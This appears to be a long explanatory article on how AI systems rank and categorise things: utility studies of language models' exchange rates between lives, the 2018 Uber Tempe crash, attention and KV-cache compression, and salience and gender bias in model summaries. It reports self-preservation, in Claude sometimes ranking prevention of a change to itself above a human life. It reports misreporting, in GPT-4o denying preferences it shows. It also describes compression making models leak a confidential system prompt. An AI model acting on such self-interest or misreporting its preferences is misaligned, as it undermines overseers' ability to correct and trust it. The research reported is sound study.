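This exercise supports only modest conclusions. All four chatbots are now several generations old, and one answer per question, like one picture per prompt, is not a measurement. The researchers grouped the answers by interpretation, and other readers might group them differently. The chatbots' descriptions of themselves are even weaker evidence. Bard wrote that its "internal model of the world refines and adjusts" as it receives new data, but a model's weights don't change during a chat.

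Defaulting to the biological individual is not obviously a mistake, since most people who ask what a human is probably expect that. The default could do more harm when the question is practical. Someone who asks how to divide land that a whole clan regards as its own may get advice that makes sense only for separate owners. Haghighi and colleagues did not test such cases.

### Exchange rates between lives

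A model can treat everyone as a person and still value some people more than others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences by giving language models pairs of outcomes and asking, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to reply "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, because the order often affects which option a model chooses.

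They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. Since models don't always answer the same way, the method treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the standard function that turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the two means are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it is Φ(1), or about 84%. A program searches for the means and variances that best match the model's choices.

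To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people as well as the country. For each country X, they fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X,

where N is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, a_X is how strongly the number affects the utility, and b_X is the utility of a single life. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another.

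Suppose a = 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b = 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3. Ten American lives also have a utility of about 2.3, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so the exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this rate for GPT-4o. They also found that the model valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They call these "deeply ingrained biases" and add that the same model may deny having any such preference when asked directly.

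The formula can make a mild preference look extreme. When two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). In the example, halving a to 0.5 while keeping the difference in b at 2.3 would raise the rate from 10 to about 100. A model whose answers depend little on the number of lives will therefore produce huge exchange rates from small differences between countries. Mazeika and colleagues dropped groups whose curves fitted badly, but a nearly flat curve can fit very well. It is impossible to tell from an exchange rate alone whether a model strongly favours one country or barely responds to the numbers.

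The wording of the question is also a problem, because it presents each option as an observation about the world and has the model choose which world it prefers. News that ten people in Norway had escaped starvation would be partly bad news, because it would mean that people in Norway were starving. A reader could prefer to hear the same news from a country already in a famine without valuing Norwegians any less. This is less of a problem for misfortunes that are equally common everywhere, but even then the question doesn't quite measure what the phrase "value of a life" suggests.

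Mazeika and colleagues had good reasons to think the answers were more than noise. They tested 23 models on 500 varied outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options or placed them within records of software work.

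### What happens when the question changes

None of those variations let the model decline to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the 11 countries in the original comparison. On a four-point scale with no middle option, some countries again ranked above others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons.

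Khan and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are "largely constructed responses" to how the questions are asked. They also found that, in a survey of opinions on social and political questions, reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

The experiment shows that GPT-4o will treat the countries equally when it can, but not what it does when it has to choose between them. Post-training may have taught the model to give the approved answer whenever one is available, which would fit Mazeika and colleagues' remark that it denies having preferences. If a hospital had one bed and two patients, "No preference" would not determine who got the bed, and consistently breaking the tie in favour of one nationality would still be discrimination.

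But a preference that only breaks ties is much weaker than an exchange rate of ten to one. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so their result doesn't directly test that figure. A better test would combine a neutral option with unequal numbers of lives. A model that values all lives equally should choose to save ten Americans over one Japanese person, while a model with GPT-4o's reported exchange rate should be indifferent.

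Other models also avoid choosing when they can, though to different degrees. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "equal preference" and "depends" in addition to the usual two options. When stating their preferences, models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Forced choices can therefore hide much indifference, and a ranking that omits it will look firmer than it is.

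*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the forced choices on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The choices covered lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species, as well as government policies. Utilities fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 93% of the remaining choices between countries and 99% of those between religions. So models other than GPT-4o also rank lives coherently. This replication didn't offer a neutral answer either, and therefore can't settle the dispute with Khan and colleagues.

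Trhlik and colleagues kept the forced choice but varied the task around it, using the same five settings as in their comparison of countries. They asked about 50 outcomes, including averting one death in each of seven world regions. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between tasks. The average correlation between rankings was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Nuclear war, for example, stayed near the bottom whatever the model was writing.

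The models' rankings of outcomes about human lives were less consistent across tasks. For each model, the researchers compared the two tasks whose rankings differed most. Averaged over the five models, the correlation between those two rankings was 0.71 for human lives, the lowest of six groups of outcomes. It was 0.42 for Qwen3 but 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose ranking barely changed.

Claude was less consistent when choosing between a human life and its own future. It always ranked preventing one death above preventing a change to the AI when the question appeared on its own, in a news article or in a Reddit post. But it ranked preventing the change higher in six of the seven regions when the question appeared in a school essay, and in two when it appeared in the video script.

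Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much exchange rates varied between tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. These rates are ratios between the utilities of two outcomes, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' rates are numbers of lives, so the factor of 2.47 can't serve as a margin of error for the ten-to-one figure. Still, an exchange rate measured in one task may be well off in another. Rewording the question, which is the usual check, changes the results much less. In the comparison of countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of tests on one model, while paraphrasing did so in 10%.

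This doesn't yet show whether the rankings affect anything except answers to questions about rankings. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility to more than 60% of open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, but these choices were still hypothetical.

Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome was either one the model had ranked high, such as saving lives in a favoured country, or one it had ranked low. Three other models judged pairs of texts without knowing which reward each text was written for. Texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

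The judges could detect differences in effort. When the researchers urged a model to do its best, the resulting text won 76.8% of the time. When success would fund something harmful, the text won only 40.5% of the time against text written with no such reward. So the prompt affected the models' work, but their own rankings of lives and policies did not.

Models' preferences may be more likely to affect other behavior than the quality of their writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model's ranking of countries seems more likely to matter when a charity asks it where to send money than when the charity asks it to write an appeal.

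## What happens when a machine has no category for what it meets?

A driving program has seconds to classify what is in front of it, and the class it assigns can determine whether the car brakes. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street with working streetlights. The car was in autonomous mode, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

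### From sensor to brake

A companion document, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, explains how the software got from a sensor reading to a decision about braking:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected objects around the car.
2. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.
3. It tracked the object's successive positions to work out its speed and direction.
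4. It predicted the object's path from this tracking history and from a goal that depended on the class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane got the goal of driving along the lane.
5. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or steering.

The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it had continuously classified them as pedestrians and measured their movement.

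Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. Suppose a woman is 3 metres from the kerb and, a second later, 4.4 metres from it. She is walking at 1.4 metres per second, so in another five seconds she will be 11.4 metres out, perhaps in front of a car. If her class changes between the two readings, the software no longer uses the first position and has no evidence that she is moving.

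### The last six seconds

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
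| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software took 4.4 seconds to get from first detecting Herzberg to predicting a collision, and in that time the car covered nearly 90 metres. Each time the software changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software still assigned her the wrong goal, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

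The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk and to a design that did not account for jaywalking. That explains why the software would have assigned no goal to a pedestrian there, but not why it failed to recognise one. Elsewhere, the NTSB says identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The list of classes also had no entry for a person pushing a bicycle, which may have made the software's label for her less stable, though the investigation did not test this.

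### A delay to prevent false alarms

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around Herzberg. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system didn't alert her.

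After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow the car only gradually, even though harder braking would reduce the speed of the impact and make a pedestrian more likely to survive. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. This was a reasonable concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking. *Don't double it* (2026), a paper on predicting the movements of hidden road users, warns that always planning for the worst can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and make a car dangerously unpredictable.

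The delay probably mattered less than the limit on how fast braking could build up. Under that limit, a car that braked immediately would slow by only ½ × 5 × 1² = 2.5 metres per second, or about 6 mph, in the first second. The larger missed opportunity came earlier, when the software had several seconds in which moderate braking would have been enough.

### Causes outside the software

The class-based predictions explain why the software responded so late, but the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

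The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, got similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

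Uber's management contributed too. About five months before the crash, the company cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division. The NTSB blamed these failings on an "inadequate safety culture." Its list of contributing factors also included Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

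In *Death By Uber 4*, Green agrees with the NTSB that people lose vigilance when they repeatedly supervise an automated system, but finds it inexplicable that the agency then named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. The agency's own evidence somewhat supports his objection. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and according to research the NTSB cites, people monitor a system less well the more reliable it is.

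The statement of probable cause does not mention the classes. A separate finding was that Uber did not manage a limitation it should have anticipated. Uber's training course prepared operators for jaywalking pedestrians, but its software could not assign jaywalking as a goal.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with new software. The software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian anywhere on a road. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. If the maximum deceleration stayed at 7 m/s², a car could lose about 13 mph in the first second instead of 6.

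Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and began leaving Volvo's emergency braking on. It also put a second operator back in each car, used a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and had a new safety department take over training.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This suggests that a better classifier could fit her into an existing class, so the software did not need a new one for people with bicycles. But the new version contained many changes, and the simulation cannot show which of them would have saved her.

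Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. By then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. A car at that speed needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so emergencies that call for hard braking should be much rarer.

### Obstacles without a class

Much recent research tries to detect obstacles without first recognising them. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) argues that the older approach, which draws a box around each vehicle or pedestrian, misses things such as overhanging branches and irregular construction debris. The alternative is to build an occupancy map by dividing the space around the car into small cells and predicting which ones contain something.

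*Latent-WAM++* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, uses a training grid that covers an area 100 metres square and 8 metres high, in cells half a metre wide. Each occupied cell belongs to one of eight classes, including "pedestrian", "bicycle", "generic object" and "background", and every other cell is "free". A mattress on the road could count as a generic object, and the car could avoid it without a class for mattresses.

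But an occupancy map would not necessarily have saved Herzberg. Uber's car detected something in the road more than five seconds before the crash, and its software already had a class, "other", for unknown objects. The software failed to predict where the object was going. An occupancy map helps with a moving obstacle only if the software also estimates the obstacle's motion without relying on a label that keeps changing. These papers describe research systems, so they do not show how cars now in commercial service treat unknown objects.

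### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

A system that has a class for pedestrians may still recognise some people less reliably than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on street photographs from Europe and the United States. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. One of the most accurate detectors, Faster RCNN, missed 5% of adults but 26% of children.

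Detectors missed children much more often than adults, both by day and at night. At night, the average detector missed 63% of children and 38% of adults. Size is a likely reason, because children take up less of a picture and detectors struggle with small objects.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found almost no average difference, with detectors missing 29.7% of darker-skinned and 30.2% of lighter-skinned pedestrians. The three detectors that showed a significant gap all missed lighter-skinned people more often. But *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes earlier tests, also with detectors such as Faster RCNN, in which predictions were more often correct for light-skinned people. Li and colleagues compared skin tones in only one of their four datasets, which had 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, so their result does not rule out a gap under other conditions.

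Detection also depends on posture. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on about 195,000 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than those seen from the front, and 6.3 points more often than those seen from behind. People crossing the road are usually side-on to the driver.

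A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and engineers set the minimum score for accepting one. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more people, the same trade-off Uber faced with its delay. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, the share of pedestrians missed by YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector, rose from 20% to 62%.

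All of these tests used single camera images. A car films continuously and may also have radar and lidar, so it could detect a child whom its camera software missed in one frame. The miss rates therefore don't estimate how often a car would fail to detect a child, and a smaller gap could remain after the car combines its sensors.

### One crash and 50,000 trips

The Tempe data show that changing an object's class could erase the evidence of its movement just when the car needed it, but one crash cannot show how often this happened. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalking pedestrians in autonomous mode. No test car had hit a pedestrian in any of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents. The software may have classified those jaywalkers consistently, the operators may have braked, or the pedestrians may have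 waited for the car to pass. To tell these explanations apart, Uber would have had to search its recordings for people crossing the road and count how often their class changed as they crossed.

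## How does a language model decide which parts of a text matter?

Uber's engineers had listed the classes their car could assign to an object, but nobody writes such a list for the parts of a text. Each time a language model produces a word, it calculates how much every earlier word should affect the result. This calculation is called attention, but despite the name, the words that get the most attention are often not the ones that matter most. What a model leaves out of a short summary is better evidence of its priorities than attention is, and these priorities can differ from those of the people who need the summary.

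### How attention works

For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers. Roughly speaking, the query represents what sort of information would be useful at this point in the text, the key represents what sort a token offers, and the value is the information itself. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, give the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

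Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is how many numbers each key has. QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of a query and a key, which is the sum of products in the numerator of the cosine similarity formula. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results.

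Suppose a model has read "the bridge collapsed" and must produce the next word. It compares the query of the last word with all three keys. Each key has four numbers, so √d = 2. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Query times key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| bridge | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| collapsed | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

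The model uses these weights to average the values. Real values are long lists of numbers, but suppose each is a single number: 0 for "the", 6 for "bridge" and 3 for "collapsed". The weighted average is 0.09 × 0 + 0.67 × 6 + 0.24 × 3, or about 4.7, which the model uses in later calculations.

The numbers that produce the queries, keys and values are learned in training; no engineer specified that "bridge" should outweigh "the". Each layer of the model runs many of these calculations side by side, in units called attention heads. After the first layer, the numbers for "collapsed" contain information about "bridge", so a later layer's weight on "collapsed" applies to information from both words.

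### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Researchers used to colour the words of a text by their attention weights and present the picture as an explanation of the model's answer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the weights do explain the answer. In the paper's main example, a model gives a film review a score of 0.01, which means clearly negative, with high attention weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights, with high weight on "was", that produced the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the score by only 0.006.

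They also compared attention with two more direct measures of a word's effect: how far the prediction moves when the word is removed, and the gradient, which estimates the effect of a very small change to the word. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. For film reviews, attention scored 0.37 against the gradient and about 0.30 against removal. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, all the scores were between 0.05 and 0.14. The two direct measures agreed with each other noticeably better than either did with attention.

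These models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions, so the numbers for "was" also contain information about the words around it. This probably explains much of the result. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler model that processed each word separately, agreement with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument that attention fails as an explanation because other weights can produce the same prediction. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that produced them and searched for new ones separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them all to one number, so many combinations of weights will give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention offers one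 possible explanation of a prediction, and that the existence of others doesn't refute it.

They also pointed out that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. When they gave every word equal weight, a model that sorted news into business and world stories scored 0.960 instead of 0.964 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a task can't show whether attention explains anything. Equal weights lowered the score more for detecting diabetes in hospital records, from 0.775 to 0.706.

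In a further test, Wiegreffe and Pinter copied attention weights into a simpler model that processed each word separately. On the diabetes records, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the copied weights. They also trained a model to match the original model's predictions using very different attention weights. Copying those weights into the simpler model gave a score of only 0.503, which supports the original weights as a guide to which words are useful. But on a similar task about anaemia, the deliberately different weights did as well as the originals.

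Attention weights can carry information about which words are useful without showing which words produced a particular answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method for training models to put little weight on certain words while still relying on them. It also notes that the debate over whether attention explains a model's answers mostly concerned simple classifiers with a single attention step. Current language models have many layers of attention, which makes any one weight harder to interpret.

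### Why the first word gets so much attention

Current models give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes gets 20–50% of the total, even when it is only a marker for the start of the text. If attention were spread equally over a text of 1,000 tokens, each token would get 0.1%.

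According to the guide, this happens because softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier word is useful. In the bridge example, "the" had a value of 0. If its weight rose to 0.9 and the other weights shrank in proportion, the result would fall from 4.7 to about 0.5, and this attention head would contribute almost nothing. A model can therefore nearly switch off a head by giving most of the weight to a token with a small value.

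The first token suits this purpose because of its position. A language model calculates the numbers for each token from only that token and earlier ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later token can therefore draw on the first, and that attention never changes the first token.

Repetition can have a similar effect. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a text repeats a word such as "the" over and over, the repeats can get about as much attention as the first token, though few readers would think them important. A small set of neurons is responsible in both cases.

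Sinks may still be useful to the model, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, describes the view that sinks limit how much information from different tokens gets mixed. It also cites a recent analysis that found that the sinks themselves held structured information that affected the output. Neither view implies that the opening word matters to the meaning of the text.

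### Deleting words to save memory

Some software does treat attention as a measure of importance, and deletes what scores low. While a model writes, it stores the key and value of every token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store, the KV cache, grows with each token and eventually slows the model down. Developers have designed various rules for deleting entries, and Chen and colleagues tested five, including these:

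- **StreamingLLM** keeps the first few tokens, because models depend on the sink, and the most recent ones. It deletes everything in between, whatever it says.
- **H2O** adds up the attention that each token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals.
- **SnapKV** looks only at the attention coming from the last few tokens, and keeps the earlier tokens that they weight most heavily.

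Suppose H2O has room for only one of two tokens. The first has received weights of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01, for a total of 0.36, and the second 0.10 three times, for a total of 0.30. H2O deletes the second, although its higher recent weight suggests that it is now more useful. The model can't recover the deleted token if a later question depends on it. All these rules have to estimate a token's importance, meaning how much it matters in general, before anyone knows which tokens will be relevant to the next question.

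Chen and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, on 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as which language to answer in. When a prompt contained several instructions, deletion affected some much sooner than others. When StreamingLLM deleted little, Llama 3 almost always answered in the right language. As StreamingLLM deleted more, the model quickly stopped doing so, and the user got no warning that an instruction was missing.

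The order of the instructions mattered too. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues compressed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every user's message. It began with an instruction to keep the system prompt confidential, followed by instructions for the task. As they removed more entries, the models still did the task well but started to reveal the confidential text. When the order was reversed, performance on the task fell quickly instead.

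The later instruction usually did better because the rules kept more of it. StreamingLLM and SnapKV favor later text by design, since StreamingLLM keeps the most recent tokens and SnapKV uses them to choose which other tokens to keep. A company that moves a sentence within its system prompt could therefore unknowingly change which instructions the model loses.

Chen and colleagues propose dividing the space fairly. If instructions X and Y have n_X and n_Y tokens, and the rule keeps b_X and b_Y of them, then

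b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y.

If instructions of 40 and 60 tokens must be reduced to 50 tokens in total, fair division keeps 20 tokens of the first and 30 of the second. Its benefit is the average of the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leaked text, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3, fair division improved StreamingLLM by 0.22, SnapKV by 0.05 and H2O by less than 0.01, which is within the margin of error.

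Keeping equal shares of the two instructions doesn't help if the rule keeps the wrong words. K-Norm, a rule that uses the size of each key instead of attention, already treated the instructions almost equally, yet the models still performed badly. Chen and colleagues also protected a few hand-picked words, including "do not disclose". Averaged over several levels of compression, this improved results for all five rules on both models, though the gain for K-Norm on Llama 3 was negligible. The rules had evidently been deleting words that a person would recognise as essential.

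Fair division also makes a value judgement, that all instructions are equally important. A company might reasonably want to keep every word of a safety warning and lose some advice about tone. The tests covered only two fairly small models and instructions compressed in advance, so they don't show how often commercial services lose instructions in this way.

### What models keep in a short summary

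Since attention is hard to interpret, another approach is to shorten a text and see what survives. Salience, in this sense, is the priority that a model gives to a piece of information, seen in what it keeps when space is short. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, measured it for 13 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. They used 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 sections on related work from papers about language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The method had four steps:

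1. The models summarised each document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words.
2. GPT-4o wrote questions that most documents of the same type should answer, such as what treatment a trial used. After the team had merged duplicates, each type of document had between 10 and 21 questions.
3. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims.
4. A checking program worked out what fraction of those claims each summary supported.

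Suppose the full answer to "Who took part?" contains four claims: the participants were adults, they had diabetes, there were 300 of them and they lived in Spain. A summary that includes only the first two claims scores 2/4 = 0.5 on this question. If 10-word summaries still score well on a question, its answer has high salience.

Even the shortest summaries of clinical trials usually included the study's purpose and the condition being treated. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. This order wasn't explained by how often the abstracts discussed each topic. Only 26% of abstracts discussed adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently.

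Each model was consistent in which claims it included in its summaries. Trienes and colleagues had each model write five summaries of every document at every length and checked whether the same claims appeared each time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.80 for trials and 0.75 for the other documents. Models from the same company were not reliably more alike than models from different companies.

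The paper also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the rankings of questions from repeated runs, but a program that chose content at random reached 0.92. Averaging over many documents makes almost any method look stable, so the 0.80 and 0.75 are better evidence.

The researchers then asked the models directly how important each question was, from 1 to 5. They gave the same task to 18 experts: three doctors for the trials and five people with relevant training for each of the other types. The table shows the correlations between the rankings, averaged over the models.

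| Documents | Experts with each other | Models' summaries with experts | Models' ratings with experts | Models' ratings with their own summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Language technology | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| All four | – | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The last column shows that the models were poor at reporting their own priorities. This is partly because their ratings varied between attempts, with an average correlation of only 0.45. But GPT-4o's ratings were fairly steady, at 0.76, and still had a correlation of only 0.50 with its summaries. This makes it risky to ask a model what it considers important, as some agent programs do when they store memories. The study doesn't show whether people are any better at this, because the experts didn't write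 summaries.

The summaries also matched the experts' priorities only weakly, and the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored only 0.35. But the experts hardly agreed with each other on astrophysics and language technology, so there was no common standard to judge the models against. The gap between models and experts is clearer for trials and meetings, where the experts shared some priorities.

Doctors gave a trial's statistically significant results the highest possible rating for importance. In the models' summaries, these results scored 2.5 on the same scale, although the models rated them 4.0 when asked. The study's recommendations scored 4.6 in the summaries, but the doctors rated them 2.0. One doctor thought readers should draw their own conclusions.

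Some of this difference may come from the scoring. A trial can report a dozen statistical results, and a summary that includes only the main one would support few of the claims in the full answer. The comparison with experts also used the 200-word summaries of trial abstracts that averaged only 290 words, so the models had little to leave out. The program that chose content at random had a correlation of 0.31 with the doctors' judgments, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 0.24. On meeting transcripts, which averaged almost 11,000 words, the random program scored 0.16 and several of the models scored above 0.5. The method seems to work much better when the summary has to leave out most of the document.

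Trienes and colleagues advise users to state their priorities in the prompt or build them into training. A hospital could, for example, instruct a model to always include the main result and its statistical significance. This approach works only for priorities that someone has thought to write down.

### Men's and women's care records

A summary can also prioritise the same facts differently depending on whom they concern. Social workers in England have begun to use language models to summarise case notes, which can go back decades. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, tested this use with the records of 617 older people from one London local authority. Each record described a person's needs in 200 to 500 words.

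Rickman used Llama 3 to make a second version of each record with only the gender changed, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Software checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and words. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific parts of the body, because changing the gender could change their meaning. Comparing the two versions is a counterfactual test, because only one feature of the input differs.

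Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B came out in 2024, while BART and T5 dated from 2019 and served as a baseline. Rickman counted words from four lists covering physical health, mental health, appearance and subjective language.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
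|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |

Gemma used 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women, and both differences were statistically significant. With Llama 3, the counts for men were less than 1% lower, and Rickman found no significant difference on any measure.

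Gemma's bias shows more in its choice of words than in the totals, where it looks small. It described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. "Despite" was more common for women (753 against 478), often in sentences about how well a woman was managing despite her impairments. In one pair with the same record, Gemma wrote that the man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and that the woman is independent "despite her limitations".

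Other summaries of women were less detailed. One man's summary specified that he had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "health complications". Gemma was also much more likely to begin a woman's summary by describing the document, with phrases like "The text describes", which left less space for her needs.

Rickman checked whether the models had invented illnesses for men rather than omitted them for women. A search for 54 medical terms across all the summaries found only 18 invented mentions, 11 of them about women. The difference therefore came from omissions, which are harder for a busy social worker to notice because every statement in the summary is true.

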